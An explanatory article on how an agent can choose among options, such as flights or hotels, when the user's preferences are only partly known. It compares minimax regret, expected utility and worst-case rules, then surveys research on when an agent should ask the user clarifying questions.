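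When C sells out, D is never the best option left, even though neither A nor B beats it at every weight. D is worth 0.50 at every weight, while at least one of A and B is always worth 0.55 or more. An agent that had saved only the partial order could not detect this. Without C, that order leaves A, B and D unranked, and D comes first in two of the six complete rankings consistent with it.

Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, filter options this way before asking the user anything. For each option, a computer searches for weights at which it scores at least as high as every other, and the agent drops the option if there are none. They reason that the user's favourite must be best at her true weights. That is a good reason to drop D only if she has true weights. Otherwise D remains a reasonable choice, since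 she prefers neither A nor B to it.

The encyclopedia's entry also describes a much looser test, which drops an option only if its highest utility is below another option's lowest. This test is easy to compute, but it can keep options that are worse than others. For example, the discounted version of A is better than the old A, but the agent would keep both because their utility ranges overlap (0.43 to 0.71 for the discounted version and 0.41 to 0.69 for the old one).

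### Minimax regret

To pick one flight from the list, an agent needs to know how much it could lose by picking the wrong one. A partial order doesn't contain that information. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, therefore work with sets of utility functions and measure the loss in utility. The maximum regret of an option *x* is

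MR(*x*) = max over *w* of max over *y* of [*u*_w(*y*) − *u*_w(*x*)],

where *u*_w(*x*) is the utility of *x* at weight *w*, and *y* ranges over the available options. It is the furthest that *x* could fall short of the user's best option, whatever her weight turns out to be. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option for which this figure is smallest.

For each pair of flights, the largest shortfall occurs at one end of the range, so the agent needs only the utilities at 0.3 and 0.7:

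| Flight booked | Worst shortfall against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.28 | – | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 | – | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.10 | – | 0.19 |

The agent books C. If the user's weight is 0.7, she would have been 0.09 better off with A, and that is the most she can lose. Boutilier and colleagues stress the value of this guarantee. Her expected loss also cannot exceed 0.09, whatever probabilities one puts on the weights. If every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely, her expected loss is about 0.03.

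The guarantee covers only the options the agent compared. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a regret bound for one set of options does not generally hold for another. If the airline adds a flight worth 0.78 at a weight of 0.7, C's maximum regret rises to 0.18, even though the agent's information about the user has not changed.

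An agent can apply the same idea to a shortlist. Suppose it has room to show two flights and the user will pick whichever is better at her weight. If it shows A and C, she could lose 0.09 by not seeing B. If it shows A and B, she could lose at most 0.05, which happens when her weight is exactly 0.5 and she would have preferred C. The best pair therefore leaves out C, even though C is the best single flight to recommend. Viappiani and Boutilier found that under very general conditions, the best set to recommend is also the best question to ask.

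### Putting probabilities on the weights

An agent can instead assign a probability to each possible weight and choose the flight with the highest expected utility. If all weights between 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely, the average weight is 0.5, and the agent again books C.

Because utility is linear in *w*, only the average weight affects the choice. C is the best flight for any average between 3/7 and 4/7, so the agent's probabilities need only be roughly right. For the same reason, the agent books exactly what it would book for a user whose weight it knew to be 0.5. It has filled the gap in her preferences with an assumption. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin warn that wrongly claiming perfect information about utilities may lead to bad decisions. Someone who uses probabilities at least admits uncertainty about the weight, but may be just as wrong to assume that an exact weight exists.

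Boutilier and colleagues accept that probabilities are appropriate when an agent has good grounds for them. But they argue that reasonable probabilities are often hard to find for a wide range of users, while upper and lower bounds are easier to obtain and compute with. They add that procurement clients reportedly wanted a firm limit on how much money they might be losing, even if a large loss was unlikely.

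Probabilities are more useful when users make mistakes. Suppose a user with a weight of 0.45 accidentally picks A over B. An agent that trusts the answer concludes that *w* is between 0.5 and 0.7. A's maximum regret is now 0.05 and C's is still 0.09, so under minimax regret the agent books A, even though A is worth 0.515 to this user and C is worth 0.60. Equal probabilities over the new range lead to the same choice, because A is also better at the average weight of 0.6. But an agent that started with equal probabilities over the full range, and allowed for more than a one in seven chance that the answer was a mistake, would keep C. One in seven is close to the rate at which people in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment reversed their stated preferences.

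Escamocher and colleagues handle mistakes by counting them instead of using probabilities over the weights, which they say can be too slow to update while a user waits. For each of a large sample of possible weights, their program counts how many of the user's answers would be mistakes if that weight were the true one. It keeps the weights with the fewest mistakes, plus any within a fixed margin of that count, and looks for an option that is best at all of them. With a margin of one, a single answer would exclude no weights, so a mistaken first answer could not rule out the true one.

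### The best worst case

The last rule is to choose the option whose lowest possible utility is highest. A and B could each be worth as little as 0.41, D is worth 0.50 and C is worth 0.60, so the agent books C again. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) traces this approach to Maccheroni's model of a person who is unsure how to evaluate outcomes and cautious about it. The rule needs no weights. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* considers every utility function that fits a few known facts, for example that the user prefers one lottery to another and dislikes risk.

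Worst-case choice can be too cautious, especially when the agent knows little. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) names this as a main concern with worst-case models. Suppose the user's regular flight is worth 0.55 and an unfamiliar one is worth somewhere between 0.50 and 0.95. A worst-case rule would choose the regular flight because the new one might be worth only 0.50. But switching could leave her at most 0.05 worse off, while staying could leave her as much as 0.40 worse off than if she had switched, so the agent would switch under minimax regret.

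*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) gives a policy example in which the evidence has no effect on the worst-case choice. A planner knows how well off people are under an existing policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and what share of them would be better off under a new one, but not by how much. However large that share, the new policy might help those people only slightly and hurt everyone else badly, so a planner who looks only at the worst case never adopts it. A planner who uses minimax regret does take the share into account. If average welfare is 0.55 now, that planner adopts the new policy when more than 55 percent would be better off. A planner who assumed that the new policy's average welfare was halfway between its lowest and highest possible values would decide the same way.

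### When C sells out

Now take C off the market and apply every rule again.

| Rule | All four flights on sale | C sold out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep undominated flights | A, B, C | A, B, D |
| Keep possibly optimal flights | A, B, C | A, B |
| Book a necessarily optimal flight | None | None |
| Minimax regret | C (0.09) | D (0.19) |
| Expected utility, all weights equally likely | C (0.60) | A or B (0.55) |
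| Best worst case | C (0.60) | D (0.50) |

Under minimax regret and the worst-case rule, the agent books D, which is not the best flight at any weight. This can be reasonable, because A or B would suit the user better but the agent cannot tell which, and picking the wrong one could leave her up to 0.28 worse off than picking the right one. If the agent can toss a coin between A and B and values the toss at its average of 0.55, its maximum regret falls to 0.14, so under minimax regret it would toss the coin.

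A little more information can also change the choice. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization* combines probabilities with worst-case reasoning. The agent considers a set of probability distributions and picks the option whose lowest expected utility across them is highest. If the agent is confident only that the average weight is between 0.45 and 0.6, A's expected utility is at least 0.515, B's could be as low as 0.48, and D's is 0.50, so the agent would book A.

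Another compromise is to rank options by a weighted average of their lowest and highest utilities. The encyclopedia's entry describes this rule, the Hurwicz criterion, for uncertain outcomes. In the flight example, it ranks A and B above D if the agent gives the highest utility about a third of the weight or more. The user's preferences don't determine this weight, so the designer has to choose it.

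### Two ways a rule can go wrong

Under minimax regret, adding an option the agent doesn't choose can change which one it does choose. Suppose an agent has narrowed a traveller's tastes to two possible utility functions, one for someone who wants to be in the centre and one for someone who wants quiet. If it would choose hotel X over hotel Y, adding a third hotel, Z, can make it choose Y instead.

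| Hotel | Utility if she wants the centre | Utility if she wants quiet | Maximum regret, X and Y only | Maximum regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Z | 0 | 0.70 | – | 0.60 |

Under minimax regret, the agent books hotel X when the choice is between X and Y, but switches to Y when Z is added. Z raises the best utility the user could have had if she wants quiet, which increases X's maximum regret more than Y's. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this as a known difficulty with the rule. It is also a security problem for a shopping agent, because a seller who wants to sell Y could list Z as a decoy. Maximizing expected utility avoids the problem. If the two utility functions are equally likely, the expected utilities are 0.50 for X, 0.49 for Y and 0.35 for Z, so the agent chooses X with or without Z. Choosing by worst-case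 utility also avoids the problem, but leaves X and Y tied at 0.40.

The other difficulty is that the unit and zero of a utility function are arbitrary. Suppose the agent doubles every number for the traveller who wants quiet. Her preferences stay the same, but X is now worth 0.60 or 0.80, and Y is worth 0.40 or 1.16. With equal probabilities, Y has the higher expected utility, 0.78 to 0.70, and it is also the choice under minimax regret, even without Z. Boutilier (2003) found this sensitivity in decisions based on expected utility over possible utility functions, and examined when such decisions make sense.

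Worst-case choice also depends on where the utility scale's zero is set at each weight. If C is sold out and we add to every flight's utility an amount that decreases linearly from 0.2 at a weight of 0.3 to zero at 0.7, the ranking at each weight stays the same. But A's lowest utility is now 0.61 and D's is 0.50, so the agent books A instead of D. Regret and expected utility don't have this problem, because adding the same amount to every option at a given weight leaves the differences between them unchanged.

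The flight agent fixes a common scale by scoring both features from 0 to 1 and making the weights add up to 1. This convention is sensible, but it assumes that a utility gain of 0.1 matters as much to a user with a weight of 0.3 as to one with a weight of 0.7. Dominance, necessary optimality and possible optimality don't need this assumption, because they compare options only within one utility function at a time.

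### Choosing a rule

If a necessarily optimal option exists, the agent should take it, whether the gaps in its record are preferences it hasn't learned or preferences the user doesn't have.

Otherwise, when the user has an exact weight that the agent hasn't learned, expected utility suits small decisions that come up often. An agent that books hundreds of short trips for a company can base its probabilities on earlier travellers, and its mistakes will tend to average out. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia's entry, people who think that a ranking always exists, even when nobody can find it, can treat a hard choice as uncertainty about values and maximise expected utility.

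For a single expensive purchase, a good average result is less reassuring, and minimax regret puts a limit on the user's loss. If the limit is too high, the agent can use it to decide what to ask next. The agent should also check whether removing any unchosen option would change its choice, since a change would reveal a decoy like Z.

Worst-case choice makes most sense when the utility functions belong to different people, such as the members of a family travelling together, and nobody should have a miserable trip. Even then, the agent must be able to compare one person's utility with another's. For a single user, worst-case choice gives too much weight to whatever tastes would make an option look bad.

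If the user has no exact weight, the probabilities describe nothing, and regret measures the distance from a best option that doesn't exist. The agent still has the undominated list, and she could reasonably take any flight on it. When the choice matters, the agent should give her the list, since she may be able to settle it in ways the agent cannot. If the choice is trivial or she is out of reach, C is easy to defend as a compromise, because it is no more than 0.09 behind any other flight under any weight she considers reasonable. After booking C, the agent should leave its range of weights unchanged, because its own choice is not evidence of what she prefers.

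## When is another question worth asking, and which one?

Before it books flight C, the agent could ask the user one more question. The question is worth asking if the answer should improve the booking enough to justify her time and patience. The agent has to estimate that improvement before it hears the answer.

### The value of one answer

Value of information is the expected gain in the final decision from hearing an answer, before the cost of asking. The idea comes from the decision theory of the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Write *b* for the agent's probabilities over what the user might want, and *b*_y for the same probabilities after it hears the answer *y*. The best it can do without asking is

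V(*b*) = max over *x* of E_b[*u*(*x*)],

and the value of a question *q* is

VoI(*q*) = Σ_y P(*y* | *q*, *b*) · V(*b*_y) − V(*b*).

The agent finds the question with the highest value and asks it if that value outweighs the burden of asking. Otherwise, it acts on what it knows.

Suppose every weight between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally likely, and the agent is deciding whether to ask the user to choose between A and B.

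1. Without an answer, it books C, which is worth 0.60.
2. She picks A if her weight is above 0.5, which has an even chance. Her weight then averages 0.6, so A is worth 0.62 on average and the agent books it.
3. If she picks B, the agent books B, which by symmetry is also worth 0.62 on average.
4. The expected utility is 0.62 either way, so the question is worth 0.02.

The agent should therefore ask only if asking lowers the user's utility by less than 0.02. If the cheapness scale covers a $500 range of fares, 0.02 is worth about $20 to a user who weights price and speed equally.

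A question has value only if an answer could change the booking. Asking the user to choose between C and D is pointless because C is better than D at every weight. "A or C?" changes the booking only if she picks A. There is a 32 percent chance of that, and the average gain would then be 0.045, so the question is worth about 0.014. The value also depends on which options are available. If C sells out, the agent can expect only 0.55 without asking, and "A or B?" is worth 0.07.

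Mistakes quickly reduce the question's value. If the user picks the wrong flight one time in seven, her answer gives the agent no reason to switch from C, so the question is worth nothing. The calculation also assumes that she has an exact weight. If she doesn't, her answer may be arbitrary, and she doesn't actually get the gain of 0.02 that the agent calculated.

### Asking until the possible loss is small

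An agent that has no probabilities to work with can judge a question by how much it lowers minimax regret, the most the user could lose under the safest recommendation. Asking "A or B?" lowers that loss from 0.09 to 0.05, because the agent can then book whichever flight she picks.

Boutilier and colleagues built a questioning procedure on this measure:

1. Find the option with the smallest maximum regret, and the rival option that produces that regret.
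2. If the regret is below a set tolerance, recommend the option and stop.
3. Otherwise ask a question, use the answer to narrow the range of possible utilities, and go back to step 1.

Each question is about one number in the user's utility function, such as the value of extra luggage space in a hire car. The agent asks whether the number is above the midpoint of its current range, so either answer halves the range. It can phrase the question as a standard gamble.

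To decide which number to ask about, the agent can always pick the one with the widest range. If the utility function has *n* numbers, and *m* is the most that their ranges could together add to regret, this strategy is guaranteed to bring regret down to *ε* within *n* log₂(*m*/*ε*) questions. According to *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems*, an earlier and shorter account of the method by Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, no strategy is faster in the worst case. In practice, this strategy wastes questions on products that don't exist. For example, if a Passat with a certain engine never comes with a five-speed manual gearbox, the user's opinion of that combination is irrelevant.

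Under the "current solution" strategy, the agent asks about the number with the widest range among those that affect the recommended option or its rival. A variant that needs less computation instead uses the numbers that affect the option with the highest possible utility and the option with the highest guaranteed utility. On problems small enough to check, both did nearly as well as calculating the average effect of every possible question.

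Boutilier and colleagues also tested the strategies on two large problems, with these results for the current-solution strategy:

| | Hiring a car | Buying a house |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 26 | 20 |
| Possible combinations | 62 billion | 48 million |
| Regret at the start (share of the best utility) | 18% | 40% |
| Regret after questioning | Under 2% after 80 questions | Under 5% after about 120 |
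| Computing time per question | 83 seconds | 14 seconds |

Limiting the computer to five seconds per question made no visible difference, and the cheaper variant needed only a tenth of a second.

Few online shoppers would answer 80 questions, though someone configuring an expensive system might. The tests also used simulated users who always answered correctly. Real users make mistakes, which this method would not catch because it never asks a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one.

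The method has trouble with incomplete preferences too. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that if a nearly indifferent user says "I don't know", the agent should record the two utilities as close together. If the flight agent did this for a user who cannot rank A against B, it would conclude that her weight is about 0.5. Booking C would still be reasonable, but the next time the agent chose between A and B, it would treat a small discount as decisive.

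The procedure can also use comparisons between whole options, where the agent asks the user to choose between the current recommendation and its rival. Boutilier and colleagues expected this to work well but did not test it. For the flights, the agent would first ask "A or C?" If she picks A, it is the best flight at every remaining weight. If she picks C, the maximum regret is still 0.09 because B might be better, but a second question, "B or C?", identifies the best flight. When all weights are equally likely, an agent that starts with "A or C?" needs 1.68 questions on average to be certain of the best flight. It always needs two if it starts with "A or B?"

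### Why looking one question ahead can mislead

The order of questions can therefore matter more than the value of each one. Suppose asking a question reduces utility by 0.01. An agent that looks one question ahead asks "A or B?" because that question has the highest value. It then stops, with a net gain of 0.010, because a second question would add only 0.009. If it had started with "A or C?" and followed up when necessary, it would have gained 0.029 from the answers and lost 0.017 by asking, for a net gain of 0.012.

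That loss is small, but an agent that looks only one question ahead can also fail to ask anything when it should. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a circle. Two neighbouring outcomes are worth about 0.95 each to the user, and the other four are worth about 0.05 each, but the agent doesn't know which two she prefers. It can choose a safe option worth about 0.75 or any of six gambles, each giving one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal chances.

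Suppose the agent asks about one outcome and learns that she loves it. The other outcome she loves could be on either side, so the best gamble is equally likely to be worth 0.95 or 0.50. Its expected utility is 0.725, just below that of the safe option. If she doesn't love the outcome, the gambles have even lower expected utility. No single answer can change the decision, so every question has a value of zero and the agent takes the safe option. Yet two or three questions would identify the pair and lead to a gamble worth 0.95. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, and ignoring mistaken answers, the agent would give up about 0.05 to gain 0.20.

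To avoid this failure, Boutilier treats the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of a series of decisions in which the decision-maker cannot see the true state. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. A question costs something and changes the agent's probabilities, while a final decision ends the process. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to later steps, the value of holding beliefs *b* is

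V\*(*b*) = max { V(*b*), max over *q* of [Σ_y P(*y* | *q*, *b*) · V\*(*b*_y) − *c*(*q*)] }.

Because V\* also appears on the right, the value of each question includes the value of any questions that might follow it.

This equation is hard to solve because there are infinitely many possible beliefs and infinitely many gambles to ask about. Boutilier's program approximated the solution in advance. This took more than three hours for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, but the program could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. It generally asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was loose.

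### Asking during a negotiation

In some problems an agent can plan all its questions with a much simpler calculation. *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) presents one for an agent that bargains with a seller and can pause at any time to ask its user how much she values a possible deal. The method comes from Martin Weitzman's "Pandora's problem", in which a person pays to open each of several closed boxes with unknown prizes and can keep the best prize found.

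Each unknown deal gets an index *z*, which solves

E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)] = *c*,

where *x* is the uncertain value of proposing the deal and *c* is the cost of asking about it. If the agent already had something worth *z*, asking would exactly pay for itself. The agent asks about the deal with the highest index and stops when no index is above the value of the best deal it knows.

In their example, an agent is near the end of negotiations to buy software. Having no deal is worth 0.2 to the user, and each question subtracts 0.2 from the value of the outcome. The seller has proposed the first two deals and has a 50% chance of accepting the third.

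| Deal | Value to the user | Expected value of proposing or accepting it | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.325 |

For the first deal, the equation becomes (1 − *z*)²/2 = 0.2, so *z* is about 0.37. The agent asks about this deal first, even though the second has the same average and the third a higher one. If the first deal is worth more than 0.325, the agent accepts it. If not, it asks about the third deal and proposes that. A risky deal is worth asking about because it may be excellent, and the agent can move on if it is poor.

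Both questions are necessary only because Baarslag and Gerding require their agent to confirm a deal's value with the user before proposing or accepting it. The rule is meant to keep the agent from agreeing to something worse than no deal. Under it, the agent's expected value is about 0.35 after deducting the penalty for its questions. But the third deal is never worse than no deal, and proposing it without asking would give an expected value of 0.525.

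Baarslag and Gerding tested the method in 200 simulated negotiations with ten possible deals each, varying the cost of a question from 0 to 1. At costs between 0.1 and 0.7, it did significantly better than the other strategies, including one that picked questions by expected value minus cost and one that asked about everything. When questions were free, asking about everything did just as well. When a question cost more than about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and walk away.

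The index is optimal only if an answer about one deal reveals nothing about the others. The flight agent couldn't use it, because a single answer about A and B changes the expected value of every flight.

### Letting a language model estimate the value

Most of these methods need a designer to write down the possible utility functions in advance. Dong and colleagues have a language model supply the probabilities instead. The model estimates how likely each possible intention is, predicts how a user with that intention would answer each question, and revises its estimates for each possible answer. The agent then uses the one-question formula to choose from a prepared set of questions, each with a limited number of answers.

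They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In the first, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and in the second, one of 15 diseases. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. In the third, the agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and predicted which of three new flights she would prefer. In the fourth, the agent shopped online from a user's request with details removed.

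The value-of-information agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and penalty for asking, even though Dong and colleagues tuned the alternatives to each setting after seeing the results. These alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's reported confidence was high enough. A single confidence threshold is the same for animals and diseases, but the value-of-information agent kept asking about a disease for several more rounds because a correct diagnosis was worth more.

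The experimenters set the price of a question, and each question in a conversation cost the same. They varied that price in the combined animal and disease task with Gemini:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for a question was 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing, and the value-of-information agent lost points by asking. With accurate probabilities, the agent would not lose points on average by asking, so the model probably overestimated what it would learn. Its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and overestimates did the most harm for diseases. This kind of error is harder to notice when the penalty is small, because an unnecessary question then does little harm.

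### When an answer comes too late

Dong and colleagues' agent asks before it acts, but many agents discover what they don't know partway through a job. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes as work proceeds. They reason that an answer cannot repair work the agent has already done on a wrong assumption. If half the value of a job depends on work already committed, an answer can be worth at most half what it was worth at the start.

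They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it after the agent had used 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the actions the task normally takes. The agent couldn't ask for it. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts when the missing information was the goal (what to produce) or the input (which data to use). MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests how well they repair code.

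| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent should ask about goals in the first tenth of a task but can wait until about halfway through to ask about inputs. The tool-use results support this, but on the coding tasks agents did better with an answer even 90 percent of the way through than with no answer. Each result is based on only 18 to 28 model-task pairs. On a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, agents succeeded so rarely that timing made little difference.

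When agents could ask questions in the office tasks, they tended to ask late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through a task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through.

This study measures the work wasted when an answer comes late, but not the demand that questions place on the user's attention. In the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when the answer came 10 percent of the way through the task to 22 percent when it came 90 percent of the way through. If the study counted the demand on attention, asking early would look less attractive when the agent might have found the answer while working.

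A travel agent's questions probably differ in the same way. If it guesses the wrong city, it wastes the whole search, but a wrong guess about the seat affects only the last step.

### Several tasks, one person

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on which other questions are waiting for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that work for one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search old records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. Because the agents may never guess, they compare questions by how long each one holds up the work, whereas the flight agent compares them by how much each one improves a choice.

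The model penalizes each period a task remains unfinished, each search, each interruption of the person, and the time she takes to answer. Under these penalties, an agent with other work may ask sooner than an idle one, because it can keep working while it waits for her answer. An idle agent might as well search first, since it would otherwise do nothing. In one example, the records contain the answer half the time and the person is available half the time. The chance that she has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent when the agent has one unit of other work.

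The best question to answer first can also change when a third task arrives. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. Now add task C, which only she can resolve. If she starts with A, both B and C will probably have to wait for her. She should instead answer B while A's agent searches the records, because a successful search leaves her free for C. So no score that an agent calculates from its own task alone can give the right order in every case.

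Wang and colleagues instead estimate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. When two tasks have no other work left and only the person can resolve them, the estimate is the smaller of their two delay charges divided by the chance that she is available in a given period. If the charges are 4 and 1 and she is available half the time, the estimate is 1/0.5 = 2. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy based on these estimates came within 0.07 percent of the best possible policy on average.

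How much the pairwise policy saves depends heavily on the person's availability. Asking about the most urgent task cost 6 percent more than the optimum when she was always available, and 60 percent more when she was available a quarter of the time. A test with language-model agents that chose suppliers showed the same pattern. When searches were expensive and the person was always available, the two policies cost the same. When she was available a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy saved 11 percent on average, though the saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks.

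If the user has not yet formed a preference, it will not be in her records. Searching for it there wastes time, and the agent will eventually have to ask her.

### Training a model to ask better questions

An agent can also make better use of the questions its user is willing to answer. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to ask about images a user wants to create. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details from each, and rewarded the model based on the share of hidden details that its final description included. Another language model played the user and answered only the questions it was asked.

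With one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78 percent of the details, compared with 28 percent before training. Without questions, both versions recovered about 14 percent, so nearly all the improvement came from better questions. In a study with 76 people, the trained model also produced images closer to what participants wanted, with fewer questions and in less time.

The training limited how many questions the model could ask but did not penalize it for each one. The simulated user either answered as many questions as there were hidden details or lost patience at an unpredictable point before that. Training with the impatient user was supposed to teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first, but it brought no clear benefit. Even when tested with impatient users, the model trained with patient users recovered slightly more of the hidden details (69 percent,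 compared with 66 percent for the model trained with impatient users).

When the trained models could decide when to stop, they generally stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Their training hadn't covered this decision, because they had always continued until they reached the limit or the user lost patience. Limiting the number of questions also didn't penalize long ones. Training added 22 to 37 words to the average question, and the simulated users' answers grew longer too.

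### Asking now for later tasks

Even an agent that values its questions correctly for the current task may ask too little if it will serve the same user again. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give the example of a seat preference that costs 0.15 to ask about and improves each booking by 0.05. The question isn't worth asking for any single booking. If the agent stores the answer and uses it four times, it gains 0.20 and comes out ahead. In general, when each use brings the same gain, asking pays if

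expected number of uses > cost of asking ÷ gain per use.

An agent that considers only the current booking will never ask the question, however many bookings it makes. This is the same mistake as looking only one question ahead, repeated across tasks.

To measure how often this happens, they simulated users with hidden preferences and a series of tasks such as booking hotels and scheduling meetings. Over 20 tasks, 34 percent of the missing preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the answers would be reused in later tasks. An agent that judged questions only by their value to the current task asked about 5 percent of these preferences, while one that also estimated future uses asked about 80 percent. Asking about everything left users worse off than asking nothing.

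The designers set both parts of the penalty for asking a question, the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing personal information. The results depend on this penalty outweighing the benefit of asking for one task but not for many. If the penalty for the seat question were 0.04, an agent that considered only the current booking would ask it too.

The flight agent faces the same choice. If the burden of a question is 0.10 and the answer improves a typical trip by 0.02, the question is worth asking only if the agent will use the answer on more than five trips. But the gain varies from trip to trip. It is zero when one flight is best at every weight, and 0.07 when no compromise like C is available.

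### Putting a price on the user's attention

In all this work, the designers chose the cost of a question, with the partial exception of the image study, where real participants could stop whenever they liked. A rough calculation suggests that some of the chosen costs are high. Dohmen and Gerasimou's practised subjects took about eight seconds per decision. For someone who values her time at $30 an hour, eight seconds is worth about 7 cents, while the answer to "A or B?" is worth about $20. On the same scale, the cost of 0.2 in the software negotiation would be about $200 per question.

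So if questions only took up the user's time, an agent buying anything expensive should almost always ask one that might change its choice. A cost of 0.2 makes more sense for a small purchase, or when the user has to do research before she can answer. Interrupting her may also do far more harm than the loss of the seconds she spends answering, especially if several agents are competing for her attention.

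When a designer has no good estimate of how much a question burdens the user, the agent can ask its most valuable question first and let her end the conversation whenever she likes. It should then book the best option it has found so far. The agent can infer from her stopping that she has had enough questions, but not which flight she prefers.

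## How do partial orders leave room for choices that depend on context?

When the questions stop, the flight agent may still be unable to rank A, B and C. This has an advantage for the user, because a complete ranking without ties would fix her choice from every list of flights before she had seen any of them. The four flights make eleven lists of two or more, and a complete ranking allows only one pattern of choices across them. A partial order that only places C above D allows 3,456 patterns, because she can choose any flight on a list except D when C is also listed.

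She can therefore book A this week and B next week without contradicting the preferences the agent has recorded. She might be paying for herself this week and have a meeting an hour after landing next week. The record still rules out some choices, such as booking D when C is available. If the agent had recorded A and B as tied, she could also choose either one, but a small discount on one would then settle the choice.

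A user may choose for a reason that the agent's format cannot represent, as Bonatti and colleagues noted about Alice's shortlist. For example, an agent that scores only price and speed cannot record that Alice's sister lives near the airport where flight A stops.

This freedom covers only the flights the agent shows her. The agent discards D because C is cheaper and faster, but that ranking is sound only if all else is equal. If D were the flight that stopped near her sister, she might want it and never see it. The agent can reduce this risk by letting her open a list of the discarded flights, with the reason it dropped each one.

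Writing a context into the record as a condition lets the user's choices depend on context but settles them in advance. Like the diner who wants fish soup only with meat, she could tell the agent that her weight on cheapness is at most 0.4 for work trips and at least 0.6 for holidays. B is then the best of the four flights for every work trip and A for every holiday, so the agent can book either without asking. A work trip that she extends into a holiday fits neither condition. Conditions suit contexts that recur and that the agent can recognise, from a calendar for instance. Unranked options leave room for the other contexts, but only if she is there to choose.

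### What people notice when they see the options

Pu and Chen (2008), in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, observe that people are often unaware of a preference until they see an option that violates it. For example, a traveller may not think to name the airports she dislikes until a program proposes changing planes at one of them. Questions asked too early can also produce misleading answers. Someone who needs space for luggage may say she wants a minivan, and then never hear about the station wagons that would have suited her.

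Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, studied a method called example-critiquing. The program shows a few real options, the user says what she dislikes about them, and the program adds each criticism to its record of her preferences. Their example is a student who at first asks only for a low rent:

1. The program shows her a furnished room for 400 Swiss francs, 17 minutes from the university. She realises that she would prefer somewhere unfurnished.
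2. It shows her an unfurnished apartment for 600 francs, 14 minutes away. She adds that she wants to be within ten minutes.
3. It shows her an unfurnished studio for 600 francs, five minutes away, which is her favourite of the seven places on offer.

If the program had first asked whether she wanted a room, a studio or an apartment, she might have said an apartment, because apartments are more often unfurnished. That answer would have led her away from the studio.

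A program that shows only the options that best match the user's stated preferences may never remind her of the ones she left out. Viappiani and colleagues therefore added suggestions, which are options that would become attractive if the user had one more preference. For each option, the program estimates the chance that a preference about some unmentioned feature would make it better than every option that currently beats it. In simulations with 200 options, these suggestions led users to state more than 90 percent of their hidden preferences, compared with 5 percent for random suggestions. But the simulated users behaved as the method assumes, stating a preference whenever doing so would make a suggestion the best option.

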